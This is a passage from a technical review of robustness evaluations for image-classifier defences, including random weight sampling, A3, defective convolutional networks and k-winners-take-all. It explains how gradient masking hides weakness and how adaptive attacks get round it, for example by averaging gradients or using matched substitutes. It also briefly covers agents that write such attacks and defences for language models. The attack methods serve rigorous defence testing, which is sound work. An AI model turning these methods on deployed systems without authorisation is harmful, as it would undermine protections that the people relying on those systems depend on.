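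A failed check therefore shows that the attack needs repair, while a passed check leaves the matter open.

### AutoAttack and attacks built for one defence

Many designers now report AutoAttack results, partly because the attack has few settings to get wrong. Its two versions of PGD, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, adjust their own step size. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack in 2020 and tested it on more than 50 defended models. According to the summary of their results in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

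APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, and APGD-DLR uses the difference of logits ratio. For class scores z and correct class y, this loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Suppose the scores are 30, 10 and 5, and the first class is correct. The network's probability for the correct class is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient can vanish. The DLR loss is −20/25 = −0.8, and it stays at −0.8 if someone multiplies all the scores by ten, so making the network more confident in this way isn't enough to make APGD-DLR fail.

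AutoAttack would probably break the rounding example, but only through Square Attack, because its other three attacks need gradients. If the designer also adds noise to the scores, Square Attack weakens too. A person who had read the design would then replace the rounding and average out the noise, but nothing in the standard suite does this. AutoAttack leaves room for improvement even when a defense uses no such tricks. Talluri cites an attack, built to correct an imbalance between two parts of the loss, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

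Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the designer has completely specified the defence. If the designer then changes the defence, the tester has to construct the attack again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on defences for language models, still names the need for strong adaptive attacks as the main obstacle to evaluation.

AutoAttack is a sensible minimum for a modified architecture. The adaptive attack should be designed around the modified part. It should use a differentiable approximation of each discontinuous step, average gradients over random draws, and use a loss that does not become flat over the network's output range. It helps to try the attack first with the modification switched off. If the attack fails there too, the modification is not what is causing the failure.

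### Random weight sampling

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, multiply the input to an early convolutional layer by random weights,

W = μ + δ · σ,

with a fresh draw of normally distributed noise δ at every run. Training sets μ and σ. A lower limit on σ stops the training from shrinking the noise to almost nothing, and the network is also adversarially trained.

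They argue that the defense is robust because the attacker makes images on a network with one draw, δ₁, while the defender classifies them with another, δ₂. They say this turns a white-box attack into a black-box attack if the two draws have very different gradients. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were as follows.

| Robust accuracy, % | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
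| No random weights | 56.70 | 52.16 | 47.69 |
| Random weights, no lower limit on noise | 58.93 | 54.59 | 54.99 |
| Random weights, with lower limit | 66.49 | 69.48 | 73.56 |

The attacks rank in the expected order without random weights, but the order is exactly reversed with the lower limit in place, and the attack that should be strongest does worst. The gain of almost 26 points under AutoAttack, which Ma and colleagues present as a strength of the method, is better read as a sign that the attack has stopped working.

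The argument accurately describes the attack they ran, which draws δ₁ once, uses it for every attack step and then draws δ₂ to score the picture. They describe no averaging. But a white-box attacker can use many draws. In a transfer test's terms, each draw is a matched substitute that also has the target's own trained weights, and the attacker can produce as many as needed without training. Averaging over them is an ensemble attack under far better conditions than a transfer attacker normally has.

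How many draws this takes depends on how much the gradients have in common. In a simple model, each gradient is a shared part plus independent noise. If two draws have a cosine similarity of c, the average of m draws has a similarity of about

1 / √(1 + (1 − c)/(c·m))

with the true average gradient. For c = 0.1, this is 0.32 with one draw and 0.83 with 20. For c = 0.01, 20 draws reach only 0.41, and it takes 1,000 to reach 0.95. Making the gradients less alike therefore makes the attack slower, but it doesn't remove the shared part. If there were no shared part, the average score in this model wouldn't respond to the picture at all, and the network couldn't classify.

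Accuracy stayed within a point of 69% for every PGD attack with more than ten steps, which the paper presents as evidence of stability. But all the steps use the same draw, so adding steps may only fit the picture more closely to noise that the network then discards. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 59.29% after 10 steps to 60.16% after 50. Repeated evaluations on CIFAR-10 varied by only about 0.3 points, which shows that the figure is reproducible but not that the attack is strong.

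They also ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label and has no fixed budget. Under this attack, the network without random weights had 0.35% accuracy and the random one had 82.45%, barely below its clean accuracy of 83.69%. DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, and each new draw of the random weights moves that boundary. Accuracy under DeepFool was still 78.39% without the lower limit, when most of the noise had shrunk to almost zero, so the attack doesn't measure robustness here.

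Something similar may explain the AutoAttack figure. The suite stops attacking a picture as soon as one of its attacks flips the label. On a random network, one draw of the weights can flip the label by chance, and the next may well classify the picture correctly. The version of AutoAttack that averages gradients would be a better test, provided the tester also scores each picture over repeated runs. Because the network is adversarially trained, its accuracy would probably not fall to 0% as that of stochastic activation pruning did, but much of the gain over the network without random weights could still disappear.

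### Activation amplification and attenuation

Gonçalves and colleagues took more care to avoid obfuscated gradients when they designed their module, A3. Earlier scaling methods picked the largest activations outright, a step with no useful derivative. A3 instead chooses some of a layer's channels with a differentiable mask and weakens the signals by amounts that depend on the mask and the size of the activations. During training it also computes an amplified version as an example of what the network should avoid.

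They then ran the ordering checks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and A3 passed them:

- Accuracy fell as the number of PGD steps rose from 1 to 200.
- Accuracy fell as the budget rose from 2/255 to 64/255.
- Square Attack was weaker than each of the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack.

But A3's advantage shrinks to 3 points under AutoAttack, as the comparison with CAS and CIFS showed. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, it shrinks from 6.75 points under 20-step PGD to 3.44 under AutoAttack. In another experiment, which helps to explain why, they trained the ResNet-18 with A3 and then switched the module off for testing.

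| Robust accuracy, % | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.56 | 48.87 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66 | 57.01 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

Switching the module on adds 7 to 8 points under PGD but only 0.71 under C&W and 0.56 under AutoAttack. Most of the 3-point gain under AutoAttack remains with the module off, so that part comes from the way A3 changes training. The module seems mainly to make PGD less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues read the steady gap between the two networks across PGD settings as evidence against masking, but those settings all use the same kind of attack and could share the same weakness.

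One possible cause is the loss. A3 makes the network less confident. On images that 100-step PGD had pushed into a wrong class, the average top probability was about 44%, compared with 64% for the network trained without A3. When several wrong classes have similar probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient pushes towards all of them at once, while the C&W loss concentrates on the nearest one.

The mask may also contribute. Its formula simplifies to a smooth switch,

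m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z + noise)/0.1)),

where z is a learned score for the channel. This has a derivative everywhere, but when z + noise equals 1, the derivative is only about 0.0005. Without the division by 0.1, it would be about 0.2. A gradient attack thus gets almost no information about how to flip a channel's switch unless the channel is already close to flipping. Being differentiable, in other words, doesn't guarantee useful gradients.

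Gonçalves and colleagues report no attack built for A3, though several would be easy to try. The tester could use the softer switch only in the backward pass, or generate adversarial images with the module off and score them with it on. The tester should also check whether the noise in the mask is still active at test time and, if so, average over it. Until these tests are run, the 47.28% accuracy under AutoAttack should be treated as an upper bound. The possible loss is modest, since the network without A3 keeps 44.28%.

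### Automating the adaptive attack

Building an attack for every new defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate parts of the work. Talluri's AUTO-ART is an open-source framework that screens a model for masked gradients before it runs the computationally intensive attacks. It flags a model that shows at least two of three signs: an average input gradient longer than 0.1, a difference of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that changes a lot under slight noise.

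Talluri reports that the screen detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking. He chose the 0.1 threshold on those same cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the screen would detect new ones. On ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the gradient-length signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. Long gradients may just mean that a small change to the image has a large effect, as one would expect in a less robust network.

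A worse problem is that the screen can miss masked gradients in modified architectures. In the rounding example, the gradient is zero and stays zero under slight noise, so two of the three signals can never trigger and the classifier passes the screen. Talluri acknowledges that the gradient measure is less informative for parts without derivatives, and that he tested only CIFAR-10 models. A tester could still use the framework to run many attacks with little compute, but should add a direct check for gradients that are zero or nearly zero.

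A more ambitious approach gives the whole task to a language model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 working implementations of published image defences and another 24 from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent (a language model that can run code and revise its work) receives the paper and the code and must produce adversarial images.

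The agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to untidy research code. They had trouble with it too, and could get the code to run for only 46 of the 211 papers with public code that they had selected. Giving the agents a published attack on each defence didn't help much, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

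These scores are from March 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Evidence also suggests that agents have improved at this kind of work. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, although the targets were language models and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

A tester can now use such an agent as one more attacker. If it finds adversarial images, a short script can confirm that they are within the budget and that the target misclassifies them. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack may not defeat the best version of a defence, because some implementations in their set are simplified or poorly configured. If the agent fails, the designer should not report that as evidence of robustness, since the agent may never have got the code to run properly.

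## Scoring the results and wording the claim: defective convolutional networks

In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) tested one modified architecture with transfer attacks, a label-only query attack and white-box attacks. They claim in the abstract that it resists black-box attacks better than an ordinary network, and that it achieves state-of-the-art performance against transfer attacks without adversarial training. The paper contains most of the numbers needed to check these claims, but they come from different perturbation budgets, different sets of images and sometimes different networks, so comparing them directly is misleading in several places.

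### A layer with dead neurons

An ordinary convolutional layer slides small filters over its input x, adds a bias b and applies an activation function f, usually ReLU. A defective layer then multiplies the result by a mask M:

z = M ∗ f(w ⊗ x + b).

Here w holds the filter weights, ⊗ is the convolution, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. The mask M has one entry per neuron, which is 1 with probability p (the keep probability) and 0 otherwise. If four neighbouring neurons have values 0.8, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.6 and mask entries 1, 0, 0 and 1, the next layer receives 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.6. The designer draws M before training and never changes it.

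Dropout, a common training method, also sets random neurons to zero, but it picks new ones for each batch of training images, and the finished network uses all its neurons. Designers usually apply it to the later layers and keep about 90% of the neurons. Luo and colleagues mask early layers instead. In their ResNet-18, a keep probability of 0.3 keeps about 30% of the neurons in the first nine convolutional layers and permanently sets the rest to zero. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 95.33% to 91.83%.

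### The argument from shape and texture

Earlier research suggested that ordinary convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Luo and colleagues argue that most attacks alter texture but leave shape intact, so a network that relies more on shape should be harder to fool. Dead neurons scattered through the early layers stop the network from passing on fine texture accurately, while the neurons around them can still convey an outline.

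They checked this on ImageNet with a keep probability of 0.1. In one test, they cut each image into a grid of patches and shuffled them, which destroys the shape but preserves the texture within each patch. The other test used Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with heavily distorted textures but recognisable shapes. Both tests used only images whose original versions both networks had classified correctly.

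| Accuracy, % | 2 × 2 patches | 4 × 4 patches | 8 × 8 patches | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 99.53 | 84.36 | 20.08 | 15.33 |
| Defective ResNet-18 | 96.32 | 56.91 | 9.04 | 20.20 |

The defective network did worse on shuffled images and better on stylized ones, and four other architectures showed the same pattern. But the shuffling test may overstate the effect. The fixed mask disables different neurons at different positions, so a defective layer, unlike an ordinary convolutional layer, can respond differently to the same texture when it moves. Moving a patch could therefore hurt the defective network even if shape played no part. Shifting the whole image by a few pixels would be a useful control because it preserves the shape. The stylized test is less open to this objection, but the gain is about five points, and the network still misclassifies four images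 in five.

Even if the argument is right, it covers only some attackers. Its premise that attacks leave the shape intact applies only to images made on ordinary networks. Luo and colleagues themselves report that images made on a *defective* network do alter shapes, for example by adding what looks like a frog's mouth. The argument is therefore a reason to expect images from ordinary networks to transfer badly, but not to expect an attacker who owns a defective network to fail.

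### What each attacker achieved

The main transfer test used PGD with 20 steps of size 1 and an L∞ budget of ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the usual budget. The source networks were ordinary versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, SENet-18 and VGG-19. Luo and colleagues also attacked with ensembles of four of these networks, with matched substitutes, and with the target's own weights. The table gives the share of images that a ResNet-18 still classified correctly, out of those it had classified correctly before the attack.

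| Attack made on | ε | Undefended target, % | Defective target, p = 0.3, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network (five sources) | 16 | 0.94–26.97 | 67.64–86.99 |
| Four undefended networks together | 8 | 0.74–1.02 | 67.02–72.44 |
| A matched substitute with a different mask | 16 | – | 37.04 |
| A matched substitute with the same mask | 16 | – | 36.84 |
| The target itself (white-box) | 8 | 0.02 | 2.86 |

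With the same attack and budget, the defended network correctly classified 78.23% of adversarial images made on an undefended ResNet-18 and 36.84% of those made on a matched substitute. About 41 points of the apparent protection therefore depended on the attacker not building the mask into the substitute, which anyone who has read the paper can do.

That comparison assumes the matched test also used a ResNet-18. Luo and colleagues do not name the base network for that test, but ResNet-18 is the most likely, since they use it for most of their detailed experiments. For the other four architectures, the defective network at this keep probability correctly classified between 48.03% and 81.92% of the images made with an undefended network of the same type. The matched substitute lowered accuracy further than any of these, so there is a drop whichever network they used, but it could be as small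 as 11 points.

Keeping the mask secret made no visible difference. The two matched results differ by 0.2 points. If the test used 5,000 images, as the main transfer tests did, chance alone could easily shift either figure by 0.7 points. Luo and colleagues also conclude that networks with the same keep probability learn similar things regardless of which neurons are dead. An attacker who knows the rule can draw their own mask and attack just as effectively.

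The remaining fall in accuracy, from 36.84% to 2.86% or less, is protection that depends on the attacker not having the weights. It has some value when the attacker doesn't have them. An undefended ResNet-18 kept only 5.98% accuracy against adversarial images made on another undefended ResNet-18, so these images apparently transfer less between masked networks than between ordinary ones. But Luo and colleagues report only attacks from one matched substitute at a time. An ensemble of matched substitutes would be the obvious next attack, and would probably leave accuracy below 37%.

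### Substitute mismatch or masked gradients

The same experiment included targets and substitutes with a keep probability of 0.5. Combining it with the main transfer results shows what happens as the substitute becomes more or less like the target. An undefended network has, in effect, a keep probability of 1. (This again assumes a ResNet-18 throughout.)

| Correct after attack at ε = 16, % | Substitute p = 1 | Substitute p = 0.5 | Substitute p = 0.3 |
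|---|---|---|---|
| Target p = 0.5 | 53.89 | 30.90 | 40.49 |
| Target p = 0.3 | 78.23 | 59.24 | 36.84 |

Each target was most vulnerable to the substitute with its own keep probability. This is good evidence that the transfer attacks failed because the substitute and target were mismatched. If masked substitutes produced stronger images regardless of the target, the p = 0.3 substitute would have done the most damage to both targets, but it did less damage than the p = 0.5 substitute against the p = 0.5 target.

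Masked gradients would look different. Luo and colleagues say that their method involves no obfuscated gradients, and their white-box results support them:

- At ε = 4, FGSM left 54.51% correct and PGD left 18.93%, so the iterative attack was the stronger one, as it should be.
- Accuracy under PGD fell steadily with the budget, from 49.01% at ε = 2 to 18.93% at ε = 4 and 2.86% at ε = 8.
- The white-box attack did far more damage at ε = 8 than any of the PGD transfer attacks did at ε = 16.

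The results from the matched substitutes also suggest that the mask did not spoil the gradients. If it had, it would have spoiled the substitutes' gradients too, and images made on them should have transferred badly. Instead, those images transferred much better than images made on ordinary networks.

However, the white-box attack was not strong. At ε = 8 it ran ten steps of size 1, only two more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the budget, so the 2.86% accuracy is an upper bound that a longer attack would probably lower. The better results at small budgets call for the same caution. At ε = 2, the defective network kept 49.01% accuracy and the undefended one 23.80%, which may be a real gain, but the attack ran only four steps.

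Mismatch also affects how to interpret the design experiments. To decide where the mask should go, Luo and colleagues attacked different versions with adversarial images generated on an undefended DenseNet-121. With a keep probability of 0.3, masking the early layers left 86.99% of the images correctly classified, while masking the late layers left 11.77%, slightly less than using no mask. Switching off whole channels instead of single neurons also did much worse. Because all the images came from one ordinary network, the experiments mainly measured how far each design had moved away from an ordinary network, though Luo and colleagues read the results as showing which design is more robust. A designer choosing between versions should compare them under white-box attack, or at least with matched substitutes.

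### Which images to count

Luo and colleagues call their score the "successful defense rate". Except in one comparison with other defences, they count only images that the tested network classified correctly before the attack. They do this to remove the effect of differences in clean accuracy, which is reasonable if the only question is how often an attack succeeds. Robust accuracy counts all test images, because a user of the network suffers from the other errors too. The conversion is

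robust accuracy ≈ clean accuracy × defence rate.

For the ResNet-18 with p = 0.3 this gives 0.9183 × 78.23% = 71.8%. The correction is larger for networks that sacrifice more clean accuracy, and it can change which design looks best. These are the results for four keep probabilities against PGD images from an undefended ResNet-18 at ε = 16:

| Keep probability | Clean accuracy, % | Defence rate, % | Share of all images, % |
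|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91.83 | 78.23 | 71.8 |
| 0.15 | 90.15 | 92.26 | 83.2 |
| 0.1 | 87.68 | 96.27 | 84.4 |
| 0.05 | 84.53 | 97.51 | 82.4 |

The network with 95% of the neurons in its early layers disabled has the best defence rate of the four. It does worse than the 0.15 and 0.1 versions when the score also counts the images it misclassifies without an attack.

The converted figures are approximate because Luo and colleagues selected the images further. In the extended results, they kept only images that the *source* network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. The main results for PGD contain identical figures, so they probably come from the same selection. An image that one network gets wrong without any attack tends to be hard for others too, so leaving such images out makes the target look a little better.

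Dropping the images that failed to fool the source model matters more, because it affects the attacks unequally. The defective network classified 42.40–48.57% of the FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 67.64–86.99% for PGD. The headline results may therefore come from the weaker attack, since PGD can overfit to the source model. But PGD fools that model on nearly every image, while a single FGSM step fails on many. Dropping those failures leaves FGSM with the images that are easiest to fool, so the network's accuracy on all FGSM images would probably be higher than 42–49%. Scoring every image under both attacks would fix this. The published FGSM figures are a reason to doubt that the PGD results are close to the worst case, but they can't replace them.

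### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a network classifies ten clean images correctly. One attack fools it on images 1–4 and another on images 3–7, so its accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 50% under the second. Together the attacks fool it on images 1–7, so its robust accuracy is 30%. Reporting the lower score, 50%, is a common mistake, and reporting the average, 55%, overstates robustness even more.

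The general rule counts an image only if the network classifies the clean version correctly and every attack fails:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ cᵢ · sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · … · sᵢₖ,

where N is the number of test images, cᵢ is 1 if the network is right about clean image i, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if it is still right after attack j. Every other value is 0. If the network had misclassified image 10 from the start, the result in the example would be 20%.

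Published averages are not enough to apply this rule afterwards. Attacks from the five undefended sources made the defective ResNet-18 misclassify 21.77%, 32.36%, 13.01%, 17.54% and 22.43% of the images it had originally classified correctly. These losses add up to 107%, so every image could have been misclassified under at least one attack. If the five tests covered the same images, accuracy against an attacker who tries all five could be anywhere from 0% to 67.64%. It is probably well above zero, because different attacks tend to succeed on the same fragile images, but the published averages are not detailed enough for a closer estimate. A designer can avoid the problem by publishing a file with one row per image and one column per attack.

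The ensembles of undefended networks don't solve the problem either. An ensemble attack makes one image meant to fool every network in the ensemble, whereas the worst-case rule lets the attacker choose the best of several images. Both scores are useful, but they measure different things.

### Comparing at equal budgets

The ensemble attacks left 67–72% of images correctly classified, and the single-source attacks left 68–87%. This comparison probably understates the ensembles' strength, because they had half the budget (ε = 8 instead of 16). Any image within 8 of the original is also within 16, so at ε = 16 the ensembles would leave at most 67–72% correct, and probably much less.

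This reasoning works only from a smaller budget to a larger one. The white-box images at ε = 8 are also allowed at ε = 16, so white-box accuracy at ε = 16 is at most 2.86% and can safely be compared with the matched substitute's 36.84%. But the 36.84% at ε = 16 gives no upper bound for ε = 8, where the smaller budget could make the network's accuracy considerably higher.

Some attacks, such as C&W, have no fixed perturbation budget and instead balance the size of the perturbation against its effect. On C&W images made on an undefended ResNet-50, the defective network scored only 33.08%, lower than in any of the PGD transfer tests. This figure can't go in the same table as the PGD results unless the tester checks the size of each image's perturbation.

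The label-only test has a similar problem of units. Luo and colleagues ran Boundary Attack and reported how far it had to move each image, as the mean squared change per colour value. For the defective network the median was 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, with values on the 0–1 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the L2 distance is

√(3,072 × 3.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.33.

For the undefended network it was about 0.15. Both distances are below 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, so Boundary Attack fools each network on more than half of the attacked images at that budget. The undefended network's distance is close to the 0.13 that HopSkipJump reached on another ResNet after 20,000 queries, so the attack seems to have run for long enough.

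With the mask, the attacker needed a change about 2.2 times as large. Mean squared values turn that ratio into nearly five, which is a good reason to report distances instead. This network had a keep probability of 0.1 rather than 0.3, so the result belongs beside the 96.27% defence rate in the keep-probability table. The network resisted almost all the adversarial images made on an undefended ResNet-18, but an attacker who saw only its labels fooled the network on more than half the images with changes of about 1.5 grey levels per value.

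### The state-of-the-art claim

The claim of state-of-the-art performance is based on a separate comparison at ε = 8, which counts all images. The defective network in that comparison was a WideResNet with a keep probability of 0.07 in its early layers, and the adversarial images came from an undefended network of the same structure. Without the mask, this type of network kept 15.98% accuracy.

| Correct at ε = 8, % | PGD transfer | White-box |
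|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.00 | 50.0 |
| Thermometer encoding | 88.25 | 30 |
| Defective network | 88.43 | 2.86 |

The white-box results come from different experiments. Luo and colleagues report the 50.0%, and the thermometer result comes from the stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues. The 2.86% is for the ResNet-18 with p = 0.3, because Luo and colleagues report no white-box figure for the WideResNet. White-box accuracy rose from 0.12% at p = 0.5 to 2.86% at p = 0.3, so the WideResNet might do somewhat better. Even so, the defences differ by at most 2.5 points in the transfer test but by tens of points in the white-box test.

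Transfer from one undefended network is evidently too easy a test to rank the defenses. Adversarial training at ε = 8 has lower clean accuracy (87.30%, compared with 91.12% for the defective network) and takes much more computation. A designer who cares only about attackers using ordinary substitute networks could reasonably prefer the mask, but the ranking can't support a general claim about robustness.

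### Whether the white-box images change the meaning

Luo and colleagues respond to the white-box result by saying that images made on a defective network acquire recognisable shapes of the wrong class and may fool people too. If a picture of a ship has really become a picture of a frog, the network is right to call it a frog. They conclude that such images should probably not count as adversarial examples or be used to measure white-box robustness.

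In support, they showed 13 people 50 pairs of adversarial images each. One image in each pair was made on a defective network and the other on an ordinary network, and each appeared with the label its network had predicted. Participants chose the image that fitted its label better. All 13 chose the defective network's images more often, by an average of 14 choices, or about 32 to 18. If people had no preference, the chance that all 13 would lean this way would be less than 1 in 8,000, so the difference is probably real.

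But the question can't show that an image's meaning has changed, because a person can find that one image looks slightly more like a frog than another and still see a ship in both. The study would have to show each altered image alone and ask what it depicts. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, an article in *eLife*, gives a reason for caution about this kind of evidence. It reanalysed data behind an earlier claim that people can decipher adversarial images, added new experiments, and found only weak agreement between people and networks.

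The size of the perturbation also matters. The CIFAR-10 examples that Luo and colleagues print have budgets of 16 and 32 and come from networks with keep probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. They don't state the budget for the study. The 2.86% was measured at ε = 8 on a network with a keep probability of 0.3. A change of 32 grey levels may well make part of a small picture look like something else, but we could infer little from that about a change of 8.

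A stronger objection is that the set of images within 8 grey levels of a photograph is the same for every network. If changes that small could alter what most photographs show, no network could score well on those images. Yet the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure is an upper bound on their robust accuracy, but it makes it unlikely that nearly all of the defective network's errors are correct labels for a changed picture.

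The reply has some merit. User studies on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) suggest that a small Lp distance does not guarantee that two images look alike to people, and some of the white-box images may be ambiguous. Asking people to label the white-box images at ε = 8 from the ten class names would settle the question. An image counts as the network's error if they choose the original class, and should be dropped for every network in the comparison if they choose the network's class. A quicker check is to run the same images through an adversarially trained network. If it classifies most of them correctly, they still contain enough of the original class to be recognized.

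### Adding adversarial training

Luo and colleagues also trained a defective network on adversarial images. Its accuracy was 51.6% against the attack used in training, seven-step PGD at ε = 8, compared with 50.0% for an adversarially trained network without the mask. The mask therefore appears to add 1.6 points when the network is adversarially trained.

The 1.6-point difference is small, and two networks trained with different random seeds can differ by a noticeable fraction of it. There is also no result under AutoAttack or another stronger attack. The two percentages may also cover different sets of images. By the paper's own rule, the 51.6% should count only images that the masked network first classified correctly. If that network's clean accuracy is near the 87.30% listed for ordinary adversarial training, this is about 45% of all images. Luo and colleagues don't say which images the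 50.0% covers, and if it covers all of them, the mask made the network less robust.

### Wording the claim

"Robust to black-box attacks" is too broad a claim for these results. Boundary Attack is black-box, and many papers would also use that term for the attack with a matched substitute, because the attacker has no weights and no access to the target before sending the image. Both attacks fool the network on more than half of the images they attack. *Random Mask* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020) reports state-of-the-art performance against black-box attacks for a closely related design, and the same questions apply to that claim.

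The comparative claim, that a defective network resists these attacks better than an ordinary one, is much easier to defend. It held for every attack on the p = 0.3 ResNet-18 in the table of attackers, although the advantage in the white-box test was less than three points. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the base network and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-121 with the same keep probability scored only 31–38% against the ensembles at ε = 8. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, it scored 3.37% against images from an undefended DenseNet-121. A claim should therefore name the base network and the dataset, along with the norm, the budget, what the attacker had access to, the clean accuracy and the result for the undefended network.

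"At most" is the right phrase for a measured robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. "Withstood" is better than "is robust to" for a particular attack, because it describes the test result without implying that the model would withstand another attack.

With the figures converted to shares of all images, the data support a claim along these lines:

"On CIFAR-10, we fixed a random 70% of the neurons in the early layers of a ResNet-18 at zero. Clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.8%. The network withstood PGD attacks made on single undefended networks, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, for about 62–80% of test images, compared with 1–26% without the mask. Attacks made on one substitute masked by the same rule reduced this to about 34%, whether the substitute had our exact mask or a different one. An attacker with the weights reduced it to at most 2.6% at 8/255. The mask makes attacks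 from undefended networks transfer less well. We do not claim that it makes the network robust to attackers who know about it."

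## What retests of published defences found

Luo and colleagues published enough results for a reader to check most of their claims. For other architecture changes, the best evidence often comes from attacks made after the defence was published. K-winners-take-all, an activation function that keeps only the largest values in a layer, has the fullest record. Its designers tested it with white-box attacks, ordinary substitutes and matched substitutes. Two other groups then attacked it, one with the network's weights and one without them.

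### How k-winners-take-all works

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in a network with the function

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise.

Here y holds the values of all the neurons in a layer, across every channel and position. The designer sets a sparsity ratio γ, and a layer with N neurons keeps k = γN of them, rounded down. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 values. Which neurons the layer keeps depends on the image, whereas a defective network always keeps the same ones.

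This makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer has three neurons, k is 1, and the next layer multiplies their values by 3, −2 and 1 and adds the results. With values of (1.01, 1.00, 0.40), only the first neuron keeps its value, and the output is 3.03. A tiny change to the picture might turn the values into (1.00, 1.01, 0.40). Then only the second neuron keeps its value, and the output is −2.02. With ReLU, all three values would pass through, and the output would move only from 1.43 to 1.38.

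The gradient does not reflect the jump. At the first point, the derivative with respect to the second neuron is zero, even though raising that neuron by slightly more than 0.01 would lower the output by about five. In a deep network, a switch in an early layer also changes the values in later layers, which can cause more switches there.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, in a single layer with random weights, two pictures that differ by more than a certain amount almost always activate different sets of neurons, unless one is a scaled version of the other. The wider the layer, the smaller the difference needs to be. They conclude that an attacker who changes a picture even slightly will usually cross a jump.

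The theorem doesn't rule out adversarial images. Xiao and colleagues say they want adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated", which amounts to deliberate gradient masking. They did not expect BPDA to get around this masking, because the attacker would need a smooth approximation of the activation function in every layer, and they argued that the errors would build up across layers.

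The network could still be trained despite the jumps, because a small change to the weights switches neurons for only a few training images at a time. The training loss adds up over many images, so it changes fairly smoothly.

### What the designers reported

The main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). In the last column, the attacker used an undefended VGG-19 to make the PGD images.

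| Correct, % | Clean | PGD | C&W | DeepFool | Momentum attack | Transfer from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 89.3 | 13.3 | 27.9 | 55.6 | 13.1 | 62.6 |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 83.5 | 46.3 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 45.9 | 71.0 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 78.9 | 51.4 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 50.7 | 73.4 |

Xiao and colleagues took the lowest figure in each row as the network's robustness. By this measure, the new activation function added 13.1 points without adversarial training and 7.1 points with it.

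In the white-box columns, C&W was the strongest of the four attacks on the adversarially trained ReLU network, but it was 13 points weaker than PGD on the k-winners-take-all version. This is already a reason for caution, because one would expect the attacks to weaken more evenly if adversarial images had simply become rarer. C&W ran for at most 20 iterations per search, which may be too few on a loss with many jumps.

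Using k-winners-take-all instead of ReLU improved accuracy against transfer attacks by nearly 44 points without adversarial training, but by 2.4 points with it. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network scored 76.1%, slightly below its ReLU counterpart's 77.7%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement against transfer attacks is not always significant.

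They also tested with matched substitutes, a test that many designers leave out. The table shows the results without adversarial training. When the source and target are of the same type, they are two copies trained from different initial weights.

| Correct after transfer, % | Images made on a ReLU network | Images made on a k-winners-take-all network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU target | 4.8 | 75.5 |
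| k-winners-take-all target | 61.2 | 71.2 |

Xiao and colleagues compare the two same-type results, 4.8% and 71.2%, and conclude that their network is more robust to the strongest transfer attack. The bottom row suggests another explanation, because the matched substitute fooled the target on 28.8% of images, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary one. With defective networks, the matched substitute did much better than the ordinary one.

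Copying the target's activation function into the substitute hurt the attacker, so the protection did not come from a mismatch between substitute and target. The ReLU substitute's success also shows that many images that fool other networks also fool the k-winners-take-all target. PGD probably failed to find these images on the matched substitute because that substitute had the same kind of jumps as the target. It found images that exploited the jumps of one particular copy, and these rarely worked on another.

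The designers argued that their defence did not mask gradients, because their white-box attacks were still much stronger than their black-box ones. But their black-box tests used only transfer attacks and never queried the target model, so the comparison is weak evidence that the white-box attacks were effective.

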